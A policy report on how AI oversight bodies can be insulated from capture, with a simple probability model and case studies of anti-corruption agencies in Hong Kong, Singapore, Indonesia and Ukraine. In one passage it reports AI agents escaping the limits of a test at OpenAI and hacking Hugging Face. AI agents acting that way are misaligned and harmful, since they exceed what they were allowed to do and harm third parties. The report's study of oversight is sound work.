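# Independent oversight bodies for AI developers: insulation, staffing, transparency and capture

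## What an independent oversight body is and why its reports might be believed

An AI oversight body is an organisation outside the AI developers that examines their conduct or models and reports or acts on what it finds. Some are government bodies, and others are non-profits or private firms. In 2026 company heads and US officials worked on plans for a shared body that would cover several rival developers under the same rules. The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models of their time.

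Each of these companies knows far more about its own models than anyone else does, and each gains from releasing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. The firm that must decide whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. Current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind made a similar complaint in a June 2024 open letter. They wrote that the firms had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, weak obligations to share risk information with governments, and none to share it with civil society (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*).

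A developer's safety claim may be true, but it is weak evidence, because a company would probably call its model safe whether or not it was. An outsider's report is worth more only if the outsider would have found any danger and reported it.

### Setting standards, testing, auditing and punishing

The word "oversight" covers several jobs. A standard-setter writes down what counts as safe, or as properly tested. A tester runs experiments on a model, for instance to see whether it will help someone break into a computer network. An auditor's work is broader. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so an auditor may interview staff and check whether the company followed its own safety policy. A regulator, as the term is used here, can punish a developer by fining it or keeping a model off the market.

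Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review carries no consequences. That seems slightly too strong. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models before release without any power to block them, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems those tests found. But CAISI works through voluntary agreements, so it could lose its access.

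Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want to separate writing standards from testing, and to keep all AI company money out of the standards work. Companies could still pay for shared testing tools. The worry is that whoever writes the standards has a good deal of influence over who passes, long before testing begins.

### What a clean report is worth

Capture means that an oversight body is repeatedly steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of a company, an industry or a political patron. For example, an inspectorate would be captured if, year after year, it dropped findings that would delay releases by the largest developer it inspects. Even the possibility of capture does damage, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much.

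Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. An honest body that detects 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms will pass the 900 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. Since 20 of its 920 clean reports are wrong, a reader who sees a clean report should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.2%.

Now suppose that the body has a 50% chance of being captured, and that a captured body passes every model. An honest body passes 20 dangerous models and a captured one passes 100, so the average is 60. Since an average of 960 models pass in total, a clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 6.25%.

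In general, let *p* be the chance of danger beforehand, *d* the honest body's detection rate and *c* the chance of capture. Then

P(dangerous, given a clean report) = *p*(1 − *d*(1 − *c*)) / (1 − *pd*(1 − *c*)).

The body's skill and honesty affect the result only through the product *d*(1 − *c*). A body that detects 80% of dangerous models but has a 50% chance of being captured is worth as much to the reader as one known to be honest that detects 40%. Perfect detection would lower the 6.25% only to 5.3%, whereas cutting the chance of capture to 10% with the same tests would lower it to 3.0%.

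A body also becomes less believable the longer it goes without an adverse finding. An honest body would clear twenty such models in a row only about 19% of the time. A reader who initially thought capture was as likely as not should therefore put its probability at about 84% after twenty reports, all of them clean.

In this simple set-up, a captured body never issues an adverse report, so a single one would prove the body honest. But a real body that favours one developer may fail that developer's competitors, and then its adverse reports lose their value as well. This is selective enforcement: applying a rule to some parties and not to others in the same position, for reasons the rule does not recognise. An example is holding back one company's model over a fault that the body had overlooked in a rival's. Competitors therefore need grounds to believe the body as much as the public does.

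### How bodies come to serve the wrong people

The best-known account of capture is the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper. *The theory of economic regulation* argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler argued that an industry with political power asks the state for rules rather than money because subsidies attract new firms, which then take a share, while control over entry keeps them out. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since Congress created the board in 1938.

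Stigler's main example was the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had imposed by the early 1930s. Railroads stood to gain from these limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. States tended to allow heavier trucks if rail journeys were long, so that trucks threatened the railroads less, if farms had many trucks, and if roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana protected railroads more directly, limiting trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the train, but allowing 14,000 if they served only one.

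Stigler's article is closely associated with the idea of regulatory capture, but the phrase never occurs in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The article also claims too much. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses, with the famous sentence as the main example. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules can do good on balance and still favour big firms. For example, an established drug company can bear the expense of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than a small innovator can.

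A firm might seek out such rules for that reason. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this is profitable in a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A measure that raises everybody's costs also cuts the small firms' output and pushes up the price. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a price war, the strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and Salop and Scheffman observe that a mandatory product standard might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. If every new AI model had to pass $10 million worth of tests, a developer with billions in revenue would barely notice the expense, but a start-up might never release anything.

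Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a form of capture that doesn't depend on the pursuit of money, in which officials come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. Kwak says this happens because officials trust people they regard as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. In one example, staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, where an executive mistook an employee of the bank's regular regulator for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." The revolving door, meaning the movement of staff between an oversight body and the organisations it oversees, strengthens all three influences. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

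This is a good story, but it proves very little. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can show that a shared outlook decided the outcome, because an official who agrees with a bank may simply have found its argument convincing.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people allege capture much too freely, and they set a three-part test. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since almost any rule leaves somebody better off, and neither is showing that it had a motive. Writers on capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured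 a railroad president that the new railroad commission would come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a prediction and does not show what the commission went on to do.

Carpenter and Moss add two distinctions that matter for AI. The first is between weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. The second is between capture that tightens rules and capture that loosens them. Stigler worried about industries using regulation to keep competitors out, but many of the complaints in recent decades have been about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A large AI developer might want either kind, or both at once, with strict tests for newcomers and lenient ones for itself.

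The three-part test is a sound standard for accusing a body of capture, but the wrong one for deciding how far to trust it. The reader of a clean report needs only a rough value for *c*, and doubts too weak to support an accusation can still greatly reduce the report's worth.

### Insulation, vetting and public reporting

Insulation, vetting and public reporting are familiar ways to lower *c*. Insulation means rules on appointment, removal, budget and powers that make it hard for outsiders to dictate a body's decisions. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends funding that the company cannot take back, and members with fixed terms whom it can remove only for a stated reason such as misconduct. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. Vetting means checking the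 integrity, interests and security of staff before and during employment. A body might, for example, require its testers to declare any shares in AI companies and wait a year before joining one. Public reporting means publishing methods, findings and reasons so that outsiders can check them, as a court does when it gives a written judgment.

In August 2026, US officials told a handful of companies that the government would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Other companies could not know what they would be volunteering for, or whether reviewers would treat them the same as that handful.

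Formal rules can also make an oversight body look more independent than it is. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, has appointed a majority of the company's current directors. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the trust under powers that few outsiders understand.

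An oversight body can also have practical reasons for caution that no rule mentions. In July 2026 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers spent six days on the premises and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the work. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting,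 editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions without the report noting it. Their candour is to their credit and makes the findings easier to believe, but it is also direct evidence that unpaid investigators can still feel the need to stay on good terms with developers.

Independence from industry is different from independence from government, and arrangements that secure the first can easily damage the second. Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They also fear that a body run by security agencies would turn into an offshoot of the intelligence services. Hatheway doubts that a federal review under intelligence officials, with the technology giants influencing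 it directly, would be better than leaving decisions to company bosses. A citizen reading the body's reports may worry mostly about the companies' money, while a developer that has quarrelled with the president will worry about the president's influence.

### What is unusual about AI

Most of these difficulties are old. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. It counts AI tools among the prime examples of all three.

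Because there are so few frontier developers, each has more power over a body that examines them by invitation than a single bank has over an examiner with thousands of banks to examine. The body loses access to a large part of what it examines if one developer stops inviting it.

The people who could do the examining are also scarce, and most of them work for the companies. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. An oversight body will therefore have to hire from the developers and will lose staff to them, and Kwak would expect a shared outlook to form under these conditions.

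Much of the evidence is also secret, for legitimate reasons. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full texts and redacted only confidential information. Secrecy would remain a problem even if both companies acted in good faith, because details of how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Some findings, such as a working method of attack, would also be dangerous to publish.

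Secrecy also lowers the detection rate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with varying amounts of access to a model's inner workings, numbers of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors can therefore make up for limited access with queries and computing power in some tasks, but are least able to do so where the developer may be cheating. Goyal and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face case, the investigators could not query the main model involved.

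Finally, developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings and to treat the findings as expired when those assumptions fail. Nguyen and colleagues would have the body certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring rather than a single model on a single date. Either way, the body has to keep going back, and the developer could refuse it access each time.

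## Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption

Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) investigates bribery in government and business. Advocates of anti-corruption agencies in other countries nearly always cite it, along with Singapore's bureau, as proof that such agencies can work. The colonial government set it up because the public no longer trusted the police to investigate their own officers, and AI developers that test their own models have a similar problem.

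### The Godber scandal

Bribery was part of daily life in Hong Kong in the early 1970s. Wong's *Anti-Corruption Measures of the Independent Commission Against Corruption* mentions an ambulanceman who demanded money before picking up a sick person and a hospital attendant who wanted a tip for a glass of water. Corrupt police officers sold protection to gambling and drug businesses, and the office that investigated corruption was a branch of the same police force.

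In 1973 that branch gave Peter Godber, a chief superintendent, a week to account for his wealth. According to *It takes a whole society* (Johnston, 2022), Godber used his police credentials to bypass passport control at the airport and fled to England. Students led large protests, and the government asked a senior judge, Alastair Blair-Kerr, to investigate. Blair-Kerr concluded that the police should lose their anti-corruption powers. The argument he called conclusive was that the public would have more confidence in a unit "entirely independent, and separated from any department of the Government".

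The commission opened on 15 February 1974, answerable only to the Governor, Murray MacLehose. Early in 1975 it had Godber extradited, and a court sent him to prison for four years. Johnston notes controversy over how committed MacLehose was, since some historians think the real push came from London.

### One person above the Commissioner

When China took over Hong Kong in 1997, the Chief Executive, who heads the city's government, inherited the Governor's role. Under the *Independent Commission Against Corruption Ordinance* (Hong Kong e-Legislation, 2018), only the Chief Executive may direct or control the Commissioner who runs the ICAC. Article 57 of the Basic Law, the city's constitution since 1997, requires the commission to "function independently and be accountable to the Chief Executive". Independence and accountability to the Chief Executive conflict whenever the Chief Executive has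 an interest in a case.

The Chief Executive nominates the Commissioner, and Beijing appoints the nominee. The ordinance sets no fixed term and lists no grounds for removal. The Chief Executive also appoints the deputy and approves the budget and staff terms of employment.

Hong Kong's Ombudsman, who handles complaints about poor administration, is much better protected from dismissal than the ICAC Commissioner. Under *The Ombudsman Ordinance* (2018), the Ombudsman serves a five-year term, and the Chief Executive can end it early only for misbehaviour or inability to do the job, and only if the legislature agrees. Hong Kong's lawmakers therefore knew how to write for-cause protection, but they did not give it to the Commissioner, whose staff can arrest people.

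Only the Chief Executive can give the Commissioner orders, but a Hong Kong court has held that this power has limits. The Hong Kong government also told legislators in 2014 that the Commissioner must investigate suspected bribery by anyone, including the Chief Executive.

### Hiring, checking and dismissing staff

The founders wanted investigators who had no obligations to the local police. The first Commissioner, Jack Cater, was a career administrator, and the commission hired experienced detectives from British police forces. The ordinance bars the Commissioner from holding any other government job while in office. According to the ICAC, it now has about 1,400 staff, most of them on contracts, and more than half have served for over ten years. The commission can quietly part with people it no longer trusts by declining to renew their contracts.

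The original *Independent Commission Against Corruption Ordinance* also let the Commissioner dismiss an officer "without assigning any reason". One argument for this power is that corruption is hard to prove and one corrupt investigator can ruin many cases. But a Commissioner could also use it to remove an honest investigator who was getting close to someone the Commissioner wanted to protect. Legislators changed the rule in 1996. The Commissioner must now give written reasons, allow at least seven days for a reply and consult an advisory committee. A dismissed officer has 21 days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the Chief Executive, so it offers little protection to someone who was investigating the government.

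An internal unit called L Group investigates corruption allegations and breaches of discipline among ICAC staff. Fraser reported in *'Integrity checks' led to ICAC suspensions* that the unit's routine checks covered officers' business interests and their travel in and out of Hong Kong, and that one set of checks led to six officers being suspended. But the ICAC must report every allegation of corruption against its staff to the Secretary for Justice, the government's chief legal officer, who decides whether the ICAC or another agency should investigate.

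### Citizen committees and the decision to prosecute

An investigator can protect a suspect by quietly dropping the case. To prevent this, the ICAC does not drop an investigation until the Operations Review Committee, made up mostly of private citizens, has reviewed it. The committee's terms of reference also entitle it to information about every corruption complaint, and to reports on investigations lasting over a year and on suspects who have been on bail for more than six months.

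According to the ICAC's advisory committee reports for 2025, the committee had 13 citizens and four officials, and met eight times. A rotating panel of three citizens held eight sittings and considered 1,570 completed minor investigations and 341 complaints that the commission could not pursue. That is about 239 files a sitting, or two minutes each if a sitting lasted eight hours. The panel can't have gone over the evidence in most of them. Its review may still deter misconduct, because an investigator who improperly drops a case doesn't know which files the panel will ask about.

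The committee's membership is a bigger weakness. The Chief Executive appoints the citizens, and the officials include the Secretary for Justice and the Commissioner of Police, or their representatives. The police seat is odd because the ICAC was founded to take corruption cases away from the police, and it reports on its investigations to this committee. The head of the ICAC also used to chair the committee. According to *Public Order*, a government yearbook chapter, a review in the 1990s recommended lay chairmen for the commission's committees. A citizen now chairs this one.

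A separate committee considers complaints against ICAC officers, but the ICAC investigates them itself. According to the Hong Kong government, the ICAC judged in 2025 that seven complaints did not deserve a full investigation, and the committee agreed every time. Most of the seven were irrational or repeated earlier complaints, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether the committee is independent.

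The Secretary for Justice, not the ICAC, decides whether to prosecute a bribery case, which protects suspects from an overzealous commission. In 2025 prosecutors charged 175 people in 79 cases, and the conviction rate among defendants was 81%. But the Secretary belongs to the Chief Executive's government. The Secretary also has a seat on the committee that reviews the ICAC's cases, and chooses who investigates ICAC officers.

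### Reports, surveys and the supply of tips

Each year the Commissioner must send a report to the Chief Executive, who must put it before the legislature. The advisory committees also publish reports. The ICAC runs an annual opinion survey of about 1,500 randomly chosen residents, and The Standard's *ICAC to launch annual survey on public views of integrity and corruption* reported that an outside firm would conduct the 2026 survey.

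The commission relies on public trust to catch offenders. Wong writes that over 90% of its investigations start with a report from a member of the public. If people distrusted the commission, it would receive fewer tips and catch fewer offenders, however good its investigators were. In the earlier calculation, a higher perceived chance of capture, *c*, would also lower the detection rate, *d*. An AI oversight body would similarly depend on developers' employees, who will risk reporting a danger only if they expect the body to act on it.

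About 70% of the people who complained to the ICAC in 2025 gave their names. Giving a name is better evidence of trust than a survey answer, because it puts the complainant at some risk.

### Does public support protect the commission?

A 2023 study used the ICAC's own records to examine whether its popularity keeps politicians from interfering with it. The study argued that obstructing an agency people trust more is too risky for a government with a poor reputation. The main article and its *Online Appendix for Differential Public Support and the Independence of Anti-corruption Agencies* (2023) combine yearly enforcement figures from 1974 to 2019 with the annual surveys from 1992 to 2019.

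The yearly figures fit the argument. The ICAC opened an average of 3,251 investigations a year when its public support was above the median and 2,319 when it was below. The average was highest, at 3,775, in years when the commission was popular and the government was not. When the government was popular, the commission's popularity made no clear difference.

These comparisons rest on very few years, and public support for the ICAC hardly varied. The share of respondents who thought it deserved their support never fell below 95%. In a regression on 26 yearly observations, one extra percentage point of support was associated with about 660 more investigations. Such a small change in opinion is unlikely to have caused such a large change in activity, especially since the number of investigations mostly follows the number of complaints.

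The results for individual respondents are more convincing. The study found that each extra point people gave the ICAC's effectiveness on a five-point scale was associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance that they would report corruption, after controlling for age, income, education and survey year. The difference was 6.5 percentage points among people who thought corruption was widespread in government departments, and 2.7 among everyone else.

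From 1994 to 2009, the surveys also asked whether the ICAC had too much power or needed more outside supervision. People who thought the commission was effective were more likely to want it restrained, but this was mostly true of those who thought the government was clean. Those who thought the government was corrupt were much less willing to limit the commission, despite the risk that it might abuse its power. The two groups did not differ significantly before the 1997 handover.

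The study treats this tolerance as a sign of strong independence. It may be, but if people excuse an agency's overreach because they like the government even less, the agency has also lost one of the main checks on its own conduct. The study measured opinions and caseloads, which cannot show whether anyone pressured the Commissioner in a particular case.

### What the commission has achieved

Hong Kong became less corrupt. The share of survey respondents who thought corruption was common fell from 56% in 1993 to 26% in 2019, and the share who had come across it themselves fell from 9.0% to 1.6%. Hong Kong ranked 12th of 182 countries and territories in Transparency International's 2025 index of perceived corruption. Johnston notes that no such index covers Hong Kong before the ICAC existed, so nobody can measure how much changed when it opened. The World Bank's rating of corruption control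 in Hong Kong fell from 1.96 in 2010 to about 1.65 in 2020, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but was still high for the region.

The commission has also pursued very senior people. In 2012 it arrested Rafael Hui, once the city's second-highest official, who was later sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. In 2015 it charged Donald Tsang, a former Chief Executive, whose conviction was overturned on appeal. Both men had already left office, so these cases don't show whether the ICAC can act against a sitting Chief Executive.

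### The 1977 police revolt and later disputes

The ICAC faced its hardest test early, in 1977, when police officers held mass protests against its investigations of corrupt police syndicates and some attacked its offices. The Governor gave way and announced a partial amnesty. A clause that legislators added to the ordinance in 1978 still bars the Commissioner from investigating most offences committed before 1 January 1977. It makes exceptions for people who were abroad or already wanted on 5 November 1977, for suspects whom officers had already confronted with allegations, and for crimes that the head of government considers "sufficiently heinous".

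Reports of corruption fell sharply in 1977 and 1978. ICAC staff went door to door, often in the evening when people were home, to tell residents that the commission was still operating, and the number of complaints eventually recovered. The commission was designed so that the police could not give it orders, but they could still put pressure on the Governor, whom the Commissioner had to obey.

In 2013 legislators examined lavish spending by Timothy Tong, ICAC Commissioner until the previous year, and reprimanded him for "ignorance or total disregard of rules". According to the South China Morning Post's *Scandal over Tong dents ICAC support*, the share of people who thought the ICAC deserved their support fell from 98.7% to 95.6% in a year. However, about 80% said they would report corruption, the highest figure since 2009. Complaints in the first eleven months of 2014 were 11% lower than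 a year before. Samuel Chan reported that the scandal had exposed grey areas in internal oversight. L Group and the citizen committees were set up to watch the staff and their cases, but it was the legislature that called the Commissioner to account.

In 2016 the ICAC removed a senior investigator, Rebecca Li, for alleged underperformance. Another principal investigator resigned, and so many officers boycotted the annual staff dinner that the commission postponed it. Leung Chun-ying, then Chief Executive, was facing scrutiny over undeclared payments from a business deal, and critics suspected this was connected to Li's removal. Leung and the Commissioner denied it. Christy Leung reported in *Hong Kong public opinion of ICAC hits new low* that the commission's approval rating fell from 67.3 to 63.2 in five months, the lowest of any of the city's disciplined services.

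Li's removal may have been proper, but the ICAC had no good way to prove that. The denials would have been much easier to believe if the Commissioner had held a fixed term with for-cause protection and if dismissed officers could have appealed to a court.

The commission has moved closer to the government since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Its staff training now includes national security, and since 2021 it has enforced a ban on urging people to boycott elections or spoil their ballots. In July 2026 the ICAC promised to "support the Chief Executive" in improving what it called the executive-led system, even though it may have to investigate the Chief Executive. In its 2024 survey, 93.1% of respondents thought the ICAC deserved support, according to a PR Newswire release. That figure is high but below the lowest in the 2023 study.

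People still bring their complaints to the ICAC. It began investigating the Wang Fuk Court housing estate's renovation contracts the day after a fire there in November 2025. The Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reported that corruption complaints rose by about 40%, to 1,530, in the first eight months of 2026, and that those about building management and maintenance more than doubled. The commission doubled its team for such cases to nearly 100 investigators.

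This suggests that a single value of *c* is too crude to describe a real body. About 70% of the complaints in 2025 concerned private business, where the Chief Executive usually has little reason to interfere. A resident could reasonably trust the ICAC's findings about a building contractor without taking its silence about a minister as evidence that the minister has done nothing wrong.

### Singapore's bureau under the Prime Minister

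Singapore's record makes it hard to attribute Hong Kong's success against corruption mainly to the ICAC's formal independence. Singapore's Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau dates from 1952 and, like the ICAC, took over corruption cases from the police. But it belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, and its director reports to the Prime Minister. Singapore still scored better on Transparency International's index from 1997 to 2008, averaging 9.21 out of 10 against Hong Kong's 7.96. Johnston describes Singapore's approach as a mix of investigation, punishment and large pay rises for officials, under a strongly centralised government.

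The bureau's history also suggests that political backing mattered. It achieved little in the 1950s and became formidable only after Lee Kuan Yew's party took office in 1959 and passed a tougher anti-bribery law the next year. The effect of political backing is hard to isolate, though, because the bureau gained stronger legal powers at almost the same time.

Political backing probably mattered most in both cities, and separation from the police made that backing effective. Hong Kong's governors had strong reasons to support the ICAC, since they faced street protests in 1973 and had a financial centre to protect. Johnston also credits public support, arguing that the ICAC would have been much less effective without the trust it built through decades of education and outreach.

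An agency that depends on a political patron is vulnerable because the patron may lose power or withdraw support. Lithuania's anti-corruption service relied on high-level political backing and had little support among the press and public. Its director resigned under pressure soon after parliament impeached the president who had backed the service. Agencies in Indonesia and Ukraine have also come under political attack.

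If Singapore's Prime Minister refuses consent for an investigation, the constitution allows the director of the anti-corruption bureau to proceed with the agreement of the President, a separately elected head of state. Although the bureau sits inside the Prime Minister's Office, in this one respect it has more formal protection than Hong Kong's independent commission, whose ordinance gives the Commissioner no similar recourse.

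## Indonesia and Ukraine: anti-corruption agencies whose independence was attacked

Indonesia and Ukraine both drew on the design of Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption, and both created agencies that investigated very powerful people. Politicians in each country then tried to control those agencies. In Indonesia they succeeded by passing a law in 2019 that is still in force. In Ukraine, parliament put two agencies under the Prosecutor General in July 2025, then restored most of their independence nine days later.

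### The KPK's powers and the 2019 law

A 2002 law created Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK). By 2021 it had prosecuted hundreds of politicians and businessmen, according to The Jakarta Post's *Sacked KPK staff to fight dismissal in court* (2021). Its leaders could order wiretaps without outside approval. This power mattered a great deal because both parties to a bribe want to keep it secret, so a wiretap may provide the only evidence.

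A 2019 draft bill would have required the police, the Attorney General's Office and the intelligence agency to get a high court's approval for wiretaps, and exempted only the KPK. Lawmakers objected to the exemption. One of them, Arsul Sani, cited a Constitutional Court ruling that wiretapping needs a basis in law, and argued that the bill should cover every institution. Requiring outside approval is reasonable, since an agency that approves its own surveillance can easily abuse it. But *Lawmakers against KPK exception in wiretapping bill* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) notes that many lawmakers had been trying for years to take this power from the KPK. Lawmakers were also among the people the KPK was likely to investigate.

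Parliament revised the KPK law later that year. According to Ali, Aditya and Fuadi (2021), the revision created a supervisory board, placed the KPK in the executive branch and required its staff to become civil servants. Investigators would need the board's permission for wiretaps, searches and seizures. Parliament's representative later defended this requirement in court, arguing that wiretaps restrict human rights and that such a great power calls for caution (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *House*, 2020).

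On 4 May 2021 the court struck down the permission requirement. It reasoned that the board was not a law enforcement body and so had no right to authorise law enforcement (Damazo-Santos, 2021, *Indonesian anti-graft agency does not need to seek permits for wiretaps*). Activists had won on the most conspicuous part of the law, but the change to staff contracts, which looked like routine administration by comparison, did more harm.

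### The civics test

KPK employees had to take a "civic knowledge test" to become civil servants. It was meant to assess their allegiance to Pancasila, the national ideology. The KPK's leaders opened the results the day after the wiretap ruling and found that 75 people had failed. According to VOI's *Ombudsman Finds Maladministration In The Implementation Of TWK For KPK Employees*, those who failed included Novel Baswedan, a senior investigator; Yudi Purnomo, who chaired the employees' forum; and several investigators handling open corruption cases.

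The KPK's chairman, Firli Bahuri, told reporters that "as of today" the agency had no intention of firing anyone (The Jakarta Post, *Racist, unnecessary*, 2021). President Joko Widodo went further on 17 May, saying that the test should not be a reason for dismissal (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *Statement of President of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2021). Two weeks later, more than a thousand KPK employees took the civil servant's oath without the 75. By then the leadership had decided that 51 of the 75 had done too badly for retraining to help, according to the Lowy Institute's *Hobbling Indonesia's anti-corruption body*.

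Two state watchdogs investigated the test. In July the national ombudsman found widespread maladministration, including problems with the minutes of the meeting on the internal KPK regulation that was the test's only legal basis (The Jakarta Post's *Ombudsman finds KPK employee dismissal marred with mismanagement* (2021)). The ombudsman asked the KPK to give all 75 employees civil servant status by 30 October, and wrote to the president. The KPK's leaders disputed the findings. In August the National Commission on Human Rights reported "baseless stigmatization" and "illegal conduct" (The Jakarta Post's *Komnas HAM finds KPK civics test marred by rights violations* (2021)).

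The KPK had still dismissed 57 staff by the end of September, and they said that it had never shown them their results. The ombudsman and the rights commission could only make recommendations, and the KPK's own leaders wanted the dismissals to go ahead. The president had objected in public, and the agency now belonged to the executive branch that he headed, so he probably did not press his objection very hard.

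### When vetting becomes a purge

The KPK had good reason to check its staff, since criminals have an incentive to plant or bribe investigators. But an integrity check covers matters that bear on the job, such as unexplained wealth or a relative under investigation. Allegiance to an ideology has little to do with whether someone can trace a bribe, and an examiner can easily judge it lacking in someone they already dislike.

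Because the KPK withheld the results, no outsider could tell whether the 75 had failed for giving alarming answers or for annoying someone. Perhaps a few of them were unsuitable. The agency could have made that case by publishing the marking criteria, telling each person why they had failed and letting an independent panel hear appeals. It did none of this, even after two watchdogs had criticised the process, so it was natural to suspect a purge.

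A purge of this kind damages an oversight body even if no one gives an order about a particular investigation. Losing experienced investigators lowers the detection rate, *d*, in the calculation at the start of this report. The purge also raises the chance of capture, *c*, because the remaining staff have learned that they may be removed for pursuing the wrong cases.

The same thing could happen to a body that tests AI models. Its staff will need security checks because they handle trade secrets and dangerous capabilities. Most of them will have worked for a developer or have friends at one, so a government that wanted to remove an awkward tester could nearly always find a suspicious connection.

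### The KPK since the dismissals

The KPK still works under the 2019 law, which the Constitutional Court upheld against another challenge in March 2026 (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *KPK Law Clearly Defines Limits of KPK's Authority*, 2026). Its chairman, Setyo Budiyanto, said in June that President Prabowo Subianto does not intervene in law enforcement. That may be true, but an official preparing a request for resources at the president's invitation is unlikely to complain of interference. Okezone's *Prabowo Perkuat Penegak Hukum Sikat Koruptor* (2026) reports the remark alongside Setyo's plan to list the staff, money and operational support the KPK would like, after Prabowo had invited law enforcement agencies to say what they needed.

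In October 2026 a proposal to narrow the legal definition of corruption drew criticism, including from the KPK's chairman (Juwita and Lai, 2026, *Proposal to narrow definition of corruption draws flak*). So the agency's leaders can still disagree with people in power, at least about legislation. An editorial the following week, *Graft reform at a crossroads* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), said that a rewrite might modernise the law but could let corrupt elites escape by passing off their deals as business judgement. It also said that the 2019 revision had defanged the KPK.

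### How Ukraine chooses its investigators

Ukraine split anti-corruption work among several bodies. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), which started in 2015, investigates senior officials. The Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) supervises those investigations and takes the cases to court, and since 2019 a separate High Anti-Corruption Court has tried them.

An early attack on NABU came through the courts. In August 2020, the Constitutional Court annulled the decree by which the president had appointed NABU's first director, Artem Sytnyk. In September, after a motion from 50 members of parliament, it struck down parts of the law on NABU (Ukrinform's *Constitutional Court declares unconstitutional certain provisions of law on NABU*). The constitution had never given the president the power to appoint the director. *Ukraine strengthens independence of key anti-corruption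 agency* (Radina, 2021) calls this flaw a time bomb that the political elite planted in 2014. Radina, a ruling-party politician, helped write the replacement law, which parliament passed in October 2021, over a year after the first ruling. The new law moved the appointment to the Cabinet and gave foreign organisations a large part in the selection.

Under the *Law of Ukraine "On the National Anti-Corruption Bureau of Ukraine"* (NABU's English text), a panel of six chooses three finalists for director. The Cabinet picks three of the panel's members freely and the other three from names proposed by foreign and international organisations that have recently given Ukraine anti-corruption assistance. A decision needs four votes, including at least two from the foreign-proposed members. Any two of those members can therefore block a candidate whom everyone else supports.

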